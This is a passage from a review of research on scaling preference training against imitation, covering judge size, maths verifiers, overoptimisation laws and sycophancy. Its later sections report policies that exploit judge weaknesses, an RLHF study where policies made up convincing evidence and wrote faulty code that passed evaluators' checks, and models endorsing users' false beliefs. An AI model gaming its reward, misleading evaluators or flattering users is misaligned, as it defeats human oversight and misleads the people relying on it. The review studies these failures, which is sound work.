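A lead of 136 points corresponds to a 69% win rate, so these are large effects. The comparison of judges is more useful here because every policy in it started from the same 4B model. The comparison of policies measures the final quality of the stories, which includes any advantage a larger model had before training, so it can't show whether larger policies gained more or less from preference training.

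Raychev and colleagues call the fits descriptive, and the uneven results support that caution. With verdict-only judges, going from 4B to 8B raised the policy's rating by 46 points, while going from 8B to 14B raised it by 117. With reasoning judges, the 14B judge trained a slightly worse policy than the 8B one. Each combination had only one training run, and the same evaluator rated the stories and determined which snapshots counted. The formula explains 95% of the variation in ratings across these 16 runs, but the researchers did not test it on new ones.

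No people evaluated the stories. The evaluator had agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of unseen pairs of human-written stories, but this is weak evidence that it is reliable on stories that a policy has learned to write for a similar judge. In one combination with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the policy's best stories began with the same line. Someone who used the assistant regularly would notice this repetition, but an evaluator can't detect it when it compares only two stories for one prompt at a time.

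### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

The same experiments show that a more accurate judge does not always train a better policy. On human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the 32B evaluator more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. But the verdict-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, and their policies scored an average of 107 Elo points higher across all eight.

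A reversal also appeared within a single training run. A 4B reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. Large improvements in accuracy did lead to better policies, since trained judges of both kinds led to much higher peak ratings than untrained ones. With verdict-only judges, for example, the peak was 961 for the trained version and 476 for the untrained one.

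Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes do more damage to a policy. If a judge chooses between two responses whose quality differs by g and is right with probability a, its choice is better than a random one by this amount on average:

gain = (a − ½) × g

If the quality difference g is the same for every pair, the gain is proportional to the judge's accuracy above 50%, which may explain why Askell and colleagues expected policies to improve in proportion to their judges. In practice, g varies. Suppose there are ten pairs, five with a quality difference of 10 and five with a difference of 1. A judge that gets two of the small-difference pairs wrong and a judge that gets two of the large-difference pairs wrong are both 80% accurate, but the average gain is 2.55 for the first and 0.75 for the second.

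Training adds to the problem because it changes the policy, and so the text the judge has to assess. Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising a policy hard enough made the preference model's scores negatively correlated with labelers' preferences. Raychev and colleagues found some sign of overoptimisation with the reasoning judges. The 8B policy reached its best rating at around step 130 and the 4B policy at around step 320, while the two smaller policies peaked near the end of training. The larger policies may have exploited the judge's weaknesses sooner, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

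The advantage of the verdict-only judges may be partly an artefact, because the 32B evaluator also writes only a verdict and belongs to the same model family, so it may share some of their preferences. When a much larger model from that family compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from policies trained with the verdict-only judges in 42 cases, which is no better than chance. POLAR provides further evidence against relying on accuracy, since its two judges were similarly accurate but trained policies of different quality.

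### How much of the improvement reaches the assistant

Larger preference models usually train better policies, so some of their improvement reaches the assistant. On tests that mostly have right answers, doubling the preference model's size raised the policy's score by about 0.3 to 1.1 points. On stories, it raised the policy's rating by more than 100 Elo points, as judged by a model trained on Reddit votes. In the only direct comparison on ordinary conversation, the policy trained with the smaller preference model did better.

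These figures can't be turned into a percentage of the judge's improvement, because a one-point rise in accuracy on pairs is a different quantity from a one-point rise on a maths test. The relationship also varies too much between studies for a single conversion rate. POLAR's policies improved while the judge's measured accuracy hardly changed, and some of Raychev and colleagues' policies got worse as the judge's accuracy rose. The results support the direction of the effect that Askell and colleagues predicted, but not the rough proportionality.

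Raychev and colleagues also did not test whether gains grow when the policy and the judge grow together. They always kept one of the two at 4B, so they never trained a small policy with an equally small judge or their largest policy with a judge larger than 4B.

An experiment could measure the effect directly. Researchers would train preference models of at least four sizes on the same human comparisons, then use each one to train several copies of the same imitation-trained policy with different random seeds. People would compare the finished policies without knowing which was which. They would also label pairs of responses that each policy wrote during training, to measure how accurate its preference model was on the text it scored. Elo ratings and accuracy can both be converted to log-odds, so the slope of Elo against accuracy would show how much a policy gains from a given improvement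 in its preference model. With about 1,600 independent comparisons between two policies, the standard error of the win rate would be 1.25 percentage points, small enough to tell a 55% win rate from a tie.

Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. First, researchers could make preference models of different sizes equally accurate by training the smaller ones on more data, roughly three times as much for each halving in size if the summarisation results hold. If the larger preference models still trained better policies, size would matter in a way that accuracy doesn't measure. Second, researchers could repeat the experiment with policies of several sizes and continue training a copy of each by imitation. This would show whether the advantage of preference training over imitation grows as the preference model and the policy get larger together.

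## Whether the objective or the data makes the difference

Training a policy on preferences usually changes the data as well as the loss function. The policy also learns from bad responses and from feedback on text it wrote itself, and its data often takes more paid human work than the data used for imitation. If these differences in data explain its advantage, developers could get much of the same benefit by improving the data they use for imitation.

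### Unequal data budgets

Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect as many high-quality demonstrations as comparisons, so their imitation policies learned from Reddit users' own summaries. The filtered dataset contained about 123,000 posts with such summaries, while the final preference models trained on about 65,000 comparisons. But the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and the researchers spent much of their own time training and checking the labelers.

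The team also collected new comparisons as it trained new models. About 23% of the final comparisons, based on adding up the team's figures, included at least one summary from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning. The imitation data contained no feedback on the models' summaries.

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) came closer to an equal comparison. They divided budgets of up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and preference pairs, and trained each model first by imitation and then with DPO. Their main experiments used Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, general helpfulness, following precise instructions, and grade-school maths. The preference pairs for summarisation were Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons.

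With fewer than 1,000 examples, models did best when trained only on demonstrations. With more examples, a mixture of demonstrations and preference pairs did best, often one with more pairs than demonstrations. On three of the tasks, 20,000 examples (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs) brought no clear benefit over 5,000 (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 pairs), although the larger set had more of both kinds.

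Prices changed this conclusion only in extreme cases. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a human comparison, so the two cost roughly the same. For maths and instruction following, they also simulated demonstration prices from one fifth to ten times the price of a comparison. Spending mainly on demonstrations worked better only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

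Some imitation was still necessary. When the researchers applied DPO directly to pretrained models, small models barely improved on any task. Larger ones eventually improved on summarisation and instruction following, but only modestly on maths. The pretrained model often answered maths problems with a single word or phrase, and DPO penalises moving far from its original behaviour. Training on demonstrations before DPO, using less than 10% of the budget, taught the model to write out its steps and improved results on maths tests by 15 to 20%.

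This study comes closest to the test that Stiennon and colleagues could not afford, but it isn't quite the same. The summarisation demonstrations still came from Reddit users, not from paid labelers trying to write well. The study also matched the number of examples, even though each preference pair contains two responses. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The results show which kind of data was better to buy for these models, but not whether its advantage came from the losing responses or the loss function.

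### Small curated sets and the slope of imitation

The best-known case for better imitation data is *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65B LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. People judged its responses at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65% of comparisons, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%. Zhou and colleagues argued that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches them which style to answer in.

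Later work supports part of this argument. Raghavendra and colleagues report results that fit the idea that the first thousand or so demonstrations teach a model the form of a good answer. But they also cite an earlier study in which gains from more imitation data followed a power law, so improvement continued, but each further gain took much more data than the last. If the exponent were 0.1, for example, halving the remaining error would take 1,024 times as much data. *LIMA* also compared models that different companies had pretrained, so we can't tell from it what preference training would have added to the same model.

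Imitation also improves with model size. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fitted this law to models that they fine-tuned for translation and summarisation:

L(N, D) = A / (N^α × D^β) + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of fine-tuning data. The Chinchilla law adds the terms for model size and data, whereas this law multiplies them. Doubling the data therefore removes the same fraction of the reducible loss at every model size, and a larger model has a lower loss even with the same demonstrations.

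Anyone claiming that preference learning scales better than imitation has to compare preference learning with this slope, rather than assume that imitation doesn't improve. But the law describes loss, which need not change at the same rate as quality. In the InstructGPT study, human ratings kept rising while the loss on unseen demonstrations got worse.

### The same winning responses, with and without the losers

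Researchers can isolate the effect of the losing responses by training one policy to imitate the winners in a preference dataset and another on the full pairs. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, where they trained a 2.8B Pythia model to imitate the winning responses, then continued with DPO on the pairs. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy to the imitation policy in 71% of comparisons on Reddit summaries and 69% on conversations collected by Anthropic.

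Both policies were trained on the same winning responses, so better examples can't explain the difference. The DPO policy also beat those responses in 58% and 59% of comparisons, more than perfect imitation could achieve. But the DPO policy received extra training, and GPT-4 may have favoured features such as length that have little to do with quality. The experiment also covered only one model size, so it is evidence of a difference at that size but not of how the difference changes with size.

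The choice of preference objective also matters, even when the preference pairs stay the same. Xiao and colleagues trained an 8B Llama model on one set of pairs with eight different objectives and tested it on grade-school maths. The model scored 46.3% before this training and between 22.7% and 49.0% afterwards, depending on the objective. DPO scored 38.7%. The researchers' own method, DIL, scored highest, which they attribute to it lowering the probability of preferred responses less than DPO does. They tuned the competing methods thoroughly, but the comparison deserves some caution because they designed DIL.

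### Deriving RLHF from imitation

Xiao and colleagues also argue that RLHF is itself a form of imitation. They start from the ideal RLHF policy with β set to 1, which gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)), where π_ref is the reference policy. Suppose a developer trains this policy to imitate the winning responses by adjusting the scores r. Apart from a constant, the imitation loss is:

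−r_good + log [sum over all y of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y))]

Nobody can add up every possible response. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the reference policy with an even chance of picking either response in the pair. Apart from another constant, the loss becomes:

−r_good + log [exp(r_good) + exp(r_bad)] = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

This is the loss for training a preference model. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to match the distribution that the preference model's scores define.

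The derivation shows that the losing response in the preference loss represents all the alternatives, so training concentrates on distinguishing a good response from a plausible worse one. The equivalence is only approximate, because two responses are a very small sample of what a policy might write.

If RLHF and imitation have the same target, something else must explain why imitation does worse. Xiao and colleagues point to how each method measures its distance from the target. Imitation penalises a policy heavily for giving low probability to anything in the data, which encourages it to cover every kind of example. RLHF's reinforcement learning step penalises a policy for writing things that are rare in the target, which encourages it to settle on a few good responses.

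In an invented example, a question has two good answers, each making up 49% of the target, and one bad answer making up 2%. A limited model can't match this target exactly and can only learn one of the two policies below. Lower divergence is better.

| Policy | First good answer | Second good answer | Bad answer | Divergence used by imitation | Divergence used by RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 33% | 33% | 34% | 0.33 | 0.70 |
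| Narrow | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Imitation favours the broad policy, even though that policy gives the bad answer a third of the time. RLHF favours the narrow policy, which rarely gives the bad answer but has nearly stopped giving one of the good answers.

A model that matched the target exactly would have zero divergence under either measure. Xiao and colleagues do not discuss model size, but their explanation suggests that this part of RLHF's advantage should shrink as larger models and fuller data bring imitation closer to the target.

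Another part of the difference between RLHF and imitation need not shrink as models grow. Developers often set β well below 1, which moves RLHF's target further towards high-scoring responses. A one-point lead in score multiplies a response's odds by 2.7 when β is 1 but by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Imitating the winning responses, even perfectly, would not produce this shift.

### Maths verifiers

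The 2021 Anthropic study found no advantage for preference models on binary data, but *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) found a large advantage for judges on maths problems. The paper introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that many later studies use. It has 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems, each with a human-written solution.

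Their baseline was a model that imitated these solutions for 20 passes and then gave one answer to each test problem. They compared it with a system that included a verifier, a judge trained to predict whether a solution is correct:

1. They trained a generator on the same human solutions for only two passes, because longer training made its answers less varied.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labeled each one by checking its final answer.
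3. The verifier trained on these labeled solutions.

Imitation alone gave the 6B model a score of 20.6%. With a verifier added, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each test problem and the verifier chose one. On the full training set, this 6B system did slightly better than a 175B model trained by imitation alone, so the verifier improved performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size.

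The verifiers' advantage depended on the amount of data. On small training sets, verifiers did not help, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the models memorised the correct answers before learning to recognise sound reasoning. With more problems, verifiers improved much faster than imitation did. The 175B verifier also needed fewer problems than the 6B one to overtake imitation, which is some evidence that larger models get more out of the same data when trained as verifiers.

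Askell and colleagues attribute the difference between Cobbe and colleagues' results and their own to a shortage of data that weakened the imitation baseline, and this is partly plausible. Xiao and colleagues' 8B Llama model scored 46.3% on GSM8K before any preference training, more than twice the 6B model's score in 2021, so pretraining can make the imitation baseline much stronger. But if a shortage of data alone had produced the verifiers' advantage, that advantage should have been greatest on the smallest training sets, where Cobbe and colleagues found none.

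The design of the two tests may matter more. In the Anthropic study, the imitation model and the preference model each ranked the same 100 programs. In the OpenAI study, the imitation model had one attempt per problem, while the verifier could choose from 100. Some of the 30-fold gain therefore comes from having many attempts. A closer comparison would have the imitation model rank the same 100 solutions by log-probability.

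Both methods used the same human data, 7,500 problems with written solutions. The verifier also trained on up to 750,000 solutions written by the generator, which a program could label by comparing final answers. Its advantage therefore required no extra human work, only more computation and a way to check answers. No such check exists for essays or advice, so a developer who wants the same kind of data for them has to get judgements from people or from a preference model.

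### Imitating only the best outputs

Rejection sampling trains a model to imitate only the best of its own outputs, so it doesn't use a preference loss. On maths problems, these are the correct solutions. *V-STaR* (2024) explains that verifiers learn from samples drawn in a similar way, but from the incorrect solutions as well as the correct ones.

This filtered imitation is closely related to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, and the direction that raises it fastest is:

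average over sampled responses of score(y) × ∇ log π(y)

Here π(y) is the policy's probability of generating y, and ∇ log π(y) is the change in parameters that makes y more likely, as imitating y would. If correct solutions score 1 and incorrect ones score 0, only the correct ones contribute, and the update has the same direction as imitating them. The ordinary imitation loss can therefore produce some of the gains credited to reinforcement learning, as long as something selects which responses to imitate.

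Without any selection, the policy's own outputs teach it nothing on average. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove this for a variant of SPIN, a method that treats a human demonstration as the winner and the policy's own response as the loser. They show that, with a linear loss, the average update is exactly the same as in ordinary imitation. The part that pushes down the policy's own responses averages out to zero because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1:

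sum over y of π(y) × ∇ log π(y) = ∇ [sum over y of π(y)] = ∇ 1 = 0

Information about which of the policy's responses are better therefore makes the difference. A bad response is useful if a judge has compared it with another response, but much less useful if training treats everything the policy writes as bad.

A policy has less to gain from filtered imitation the more often it already succeeds. If a fraction p of its responses are correct, discarding the rest multiplies the probability of each correct response by 1/p. The KL divergence between the filtered responses and the policy is log(1/p), which is 1.61 when p is 20% and 0.11 when p is 90%. A larger policy that already solves most of the prompts therefore has little left to learn from them. Yuan and colleagues (2023) found that filtered imitation helped weaker models more. They raised a 7B LLaMA model's score on GSM8K from 35.9% to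 49.3% using correct solutions pooled from several models.

### Learning to judge before learning to write

Swamy and colleagues ask why developers train a separate preference model when DPO can train the policy directly on the preference pairs. A policy can itself score a response by the total log-probability it assigns to that response. They prove that both methods produce the same policy if preference models can express exactly the same scores as policies and training is perfect. Passing the data through a preference model also can't add information about what people prefer, so in theory the two-stage method has no advantage.

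In practice, training on a model's own outputs can work better than training on a fixed dataset, even with the same objective and human labels. Swamy and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia models on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons in two ways. In the offline version, the policy learned from the original pairs. In the online version, it wrote 25 summaries of each post, a preference model trained on the same pairs ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. Both versions started from the same imitation-trained model and took the same number of training steps, but GPT-4o preferred the summaries from the online version. Online training even improved a policy that had already finished offline training, with no new human labels.

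The researchers found that nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, so more training data does not explain the preference model's advantage. Learning from a wider variety of summaries does not explain it either. Even when all the original pairs came from a single imitation policy, online training still improved the policy that had finished offline training.

In their view, the explanation with the least evidence against it is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple rule from fewer examples, so it learns to judge well from a dataset too small to teach it to write well. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that would be best according to some simple judge, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

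Several results fit this explanation. A preference model that gave one score to the whole summary was more accurate on unseen pairs than one that had to build its score from the probabilities of individual tokens. In best-of-N sampling, a judge much smaller than the policy chose summaries almost as good as those chosen by a judge of the same size, and a much larger judge was no better. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier.

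These experiments compare two ways of learning from preferences, so they don't directly compare preference training with imitation. They show that feedback on a policy's own outputs helps when the human data are the same. The theory also extends to imitation, because a developer can train a judge to recognise good demonstrations and then train a policy against that judge.

### What the explanations predict about size

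Neither explanation implies that preference learning's advantage should grow with model size. If Xiao and colleagues are right, the part of the advantage caused by limited models and data should shrink. Swamy and colleagues' explanation is about how many examples are needed, so it implies that offline training would catch up given enough preference pairs. It also implies that a small judge may be enough, whereas Askell and colleagues expected policies to benefit from larger judges.

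The two views of judge size can both be right if some tasks are harder to judge than others. A simple judge may be enough for short Reddit summaries, while stories and reasoning problems may need a more capable one. On those harder tasks, larger preference models have usually produced better policies. Larger preference models were more accurate on summaries too, but the gain in accuracy may have been too small to improve the choice among a few samples.

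Preference learning's advantage could still grow if people use larger models for harder work. As reports and programs get longer, the difficulty of writing them may grow faster than the difficulty of judging them, and good demonstrations would become scarcer. Stiennon and colleagues expected preference learning to be most useful on tasks where good demonstrations take great skill or time. But this growth would come from the tasks, so a study that gives every model the same summaries or maths problems would not detect it.

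### Human text and text from stronger models

The benefit that better imitation data could bring also depends on who writes the data. In the 2021 Anthropic study, models imitated texts written by people or by models with at most 13 billion parameters. None of the texts came from an assistant more capable than the largest model in the comparison. The study's claim therefore concerns imitation of human writing and of modest models' outputs, both of which vary in quality.

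Developers now commonly train on responses from a stronger model, which cost less and are more consistent than human-written ones. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0023 for each maths solution from GPT-4o, roughly 1/200 to 1/400 of the price they cite for a human-written one. With these demonstrations, the best mixture of imitation and preference data was only modestly better on maths than imitation alone. The quality of the demonstrations could explain this, but so could the type of task, since maths answers are either right or wrong.

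Imitating a stronger model still depends on preference learning, because the stronger model has usually been through preference training. Its responses reflect what people preferred, and the student learns to copy them without training on any comparisons. A small model can therefore catch up with preference-trained models by imitation alone. The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to copy, and has to choose between human demonstrations and some way of judging the model's own outputs.

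## Whether a higher preference score means better alignment

In most of the results so far, a response counts as better if people prefer it or if a model trained on people's choices scores it higher. This measures alignment only if people prefer helpful, honest and harmless behaviour and can recognise it. Larger preference models usually predict people's choices better, but they also learn people's mistakes. A policy's preference score could therefore rise with size while its alignment stays the same or gets worse. There was a hint of this in the red-teaming study, where larger RLHF assistants got better safety scores from the preference model but were not clearly safer according to the people attacking them.

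### How quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues also measured how overoptimisation develops, again counting the 6B preference model's score as true quality. They optimised a 1.2B policy against preference models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters and plotted true quality against the policy's distance from its starting point:

d = √KL

The team took the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. Its square root is 1.35 when choosing the best of 16 responses and 2.43 when choosing the best of 1,000.

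The gain in true quality followed a different formula for each method, where a and b are constants fitted to the data:

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes the initial improvement, and b describes how strongly the curve bends back down. With best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25 at a distance of 2.5, and at a distance of 5 the responses are no better than the original policy's. With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b × d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment that went up to 60,000. Distances are comparable only within a method, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement.

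As the preference model grew, b fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, a hardly changed. Even a small fall in b matters. If a is 1, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the peak gain from 1.36 to 1.79. A larger preference model therefore lets developers optimise further before quality drops, and the policy ends up better. This supports the view that preference learning benefits from size. (Enlarging only the policy barely changed where the peak came.)

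Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to responses unlike those the preference model trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length well after longer answers stop being better. They also found weak evidence that preference models with the same loss on unseen pairs were equally robust, whether they reached that loss with more parameters or more data.

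Methods without a separate preference model have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's choices as the measure of true quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in plain KL. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so size helped here too.

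These curves don't account for raters' mistakes. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the labels were correct by definition because the 6B model's score was treated as true quality. They call this the main limitation of their work, since real labelers may choose responses that only appear to be what they want.

### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified model of preference learning, the gain in true quality is at most:

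σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality among responses, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula follows from the fact that the best of m random draws from a bell curve is on average about σ × √(2 log m) above the mean, and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the data contain too little information to determine which of the remaining responses are better, and further optimisation risks making the policy worse.

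To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B preference model in place of people and trained preference models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They recorded the highest true quality each model could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 responses. When the labels had no errors, a straight line in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97 to 99% of the variation in this quality. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, the same line explained about 95 to 96% for the two smaller models. For the 0.6B model, a line in log M fitted about equally well, so only the results from the larger models support the square root.

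The new law keeps the effect of preference model size but adds a bound that a larger model doesn't raise. In the theory, this bound holds however the developer uses the comparisons, so a larger preference model can only bring the policy closer to it. Raising the bound takes many more comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by 40%. The same absolute increase again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

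However, the theory may understate what a large pretrained model can do. It treats the quality of each response as independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside the dataset. A pretrained network has already learned a lot about what makes text good and can generalize from a comparison to responses that nobody has labeled. The experiments also used best-of-N and a mathematical reweighting of sampled responses that approximates ideal RLHF, rather than training policies, and they involved no human raters.

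### Errors that raters miss

The contractors in Askell and colleagues' 2021 study preferred the 52B assistant to the 13B one only 55% of the time, which the researchers attributed partly to haste. Haste alone doesn't fully explain the result, because the same contractors had told the smaller models apart. If careful raters would have preferred the 52B assistant 65% of the time, the contractors would have had to choose at random in two thirds of the comparisons to lower that to 55%. Either the differences between strong assistants are much harder to see at a glance, or the 52B model was less of an improvement than its size suggests. If the differences were hard to see, a preference model of any size trained on these choices would learn little about what separates the two assistants.

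Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training itself makes errors harder to spot. They trained 7B policies by imitation and then with RLHF on two tasks. In one, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program.

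The team used two preference models for the questions, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code. The last two columns of the table list the figure after imitation first and after RLHF second.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval from RLHF | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong responses accepted |
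|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised preference model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preference model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more responses after RLHF, although the responses were hardly more likely to be correct. With the specialised preference model, evaluators became less accurate than guessing on the story questions. The trained policy made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless.

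*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code behind this study. The preference models were never given the story, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The policy received such a short extract that about 86 to 88% of questions were impossible to answer from it. Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment that used the general preference model, but with a newer Llama policy, and gave both models the whole story. Accuracy rose during RLHF from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer policy, accuracy stayed near chance.

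They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also found shortened prompts in the programming task, but did not test how much these affected the results. Even so, their rerun is good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF misleads people as much as Wen and colleagues' figures suggest. The original experiment is more useful as evidence of what happens when the source of reward can't check whether a response is right. A rater with ten minutes to assess a long program is in the same position. Neither team varied the size of the policy. A larger policy would be right more often, so raters would have fewer errors to miss, but its remaining errors might be more convincing.

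### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by endorsing a mistaken belief. The best-known evidence that it worsens with size comes from Perez and colleagues (2022). Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) report in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that Perez and colleagues found large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. Wei and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in Google's pretrained PaLM models with 62 billion or more parameters. This behaviour grew with model size, and fine-tuning on instructions increased it further.

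The trend does not appear in every family of models. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2023) ran some of Perez and colleagues' questions on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports that among small models that score images of fantasy characters, larger models were less sycophantic (a correlation of −0.96). But such a correlation can't show that size is the cause when released models also differ in training.

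When sycophancy grows with model size, some of the growth comes from pretraining. Perez and colleagues' result therefore shows that RLHF failed to correct a fault that was worse in larger models, not that preference training makes larger models more sycophantic. That failure is still a reason not to treat rising preference scores as rising alignment.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses three tests to track sycophancy through the training of three open models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). The pushback test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The opinion test, which uses questions from Perez and colleagues, measures how often it sides with the user. The advice test measures how often it flatters users, avoids giving direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Each table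 cell lists the percentages for SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 in that order, and higher figures mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Pretrained | After imitation | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | 65.9, 78.4, 59.0 | 53.4, 60.5, 50.9 | 48.0, 63.8, 45.1 |
| Opinion | 71.4, 71.6, 72.1 | 91.8, 79.6, 84.8 | 91.8, 81.8, 92.0 |
| Advice | 41.2, 52.9, 47.5 | 76.6, 83.9, 74.5 | 74.2, 87.9, 73.7 |

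Imitation increased sycophancy by 8 to 35 points on the opinion and advice tests. Preference training increased it in four of the nine comparisons and reduced it in four, for an average rise of 0.3 points. The study tested only one size of model from each family, so it can't show whether preference training would do more harm in a larger model.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and reached a partly different conclusion. All the pretrained models moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected, while every fine-tuned version gave way more often. Some of the fine-tuned versions were trained only by imitation, so preference training isn't necessary for this behaviour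 either. In Yang and colleagues' tests, pretrained models gave way most of the time, perhaps because the simulated users followed up with arguments and citations.

The same study shows why counts of changed answers can be misleading. A model switches to the answer a user suggests only if the suggestion shifts the log-odds between the two answers by more than the original answer's lead. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 20%, a lead of 1.10 in log-odds. Another gives them 90% and 2%, a lead of 3.81. If a user suggests the wrong answer and this shifts the log-odds by 1.5 in both models, only the first changes its answer. If larger models are more certain of their answers, they could appear less sycophantic while giving the user's opinion just as much weight.

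### How preferences amplify sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the ideal RLHF policy agrees with a false belief more often than the original policy exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than correcting ones, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. This is because RLHF ideally multiplies each response's relative probability by exp(r/β). If every agreeing response scores half a point more than every correcting one and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.7. A policy that agreed 20% of the time before training would then agree 40% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time would agree only 2.7% of the time. Larger models may therefore be better protected on questions whose answers they know, but this would not help on matters of opinion.

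Because the weight grows exponentially with the score, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can outweigh the correcting responses, even if the correcting responses score higher on average. Strong optimisation can then increase sycophancy where mild optimisation would reduce it.

The researchers also tested public preference models on prompts in which a user expresses a false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling produced more agreement as N increased, but agreement fell on the rest. A policy trained with RLHF was more sycophantic overall than its imitation-trained counterpart, unlike most of the RLHF policies in Yang and colleagues' study.

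### Faulty data and possible repairs

There is good evidence that many of these faults come from the preference data and not from the method. When Wen and colleagues based rewards on whether answers were correct, the policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. Chandna and colleagues got their larger improvement by letting the policy and the preference model see the story. Shapira and colleagues found that the same optimisation reduced sycophancy wherever the preference model favoured corrections. But accurate labels do not fully solve the problem, because Gao and colleagues' policies eventually got worse even though their labels contained no errors.

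Another part of the reply is that imitation copies human faults, and Yang and colleagues' results support this. They identified in each model a pattern of activity associated with sycophancy, then measured how strongly different training datasets triggered it. In all three model families, the four datasets that triggered it most were imitation datasets. They caution that this does not prove those datasets caused the behaviour. Developers also often use preference-trained assistants to write demonstrations, so the flattery in the demonstrations may come indirectly from human preferences. And Wen and colleagues' policies had already been trained by imitation when RLHF made their errors more convincing, so preference training on poor rewards can add faults that imitation did not.

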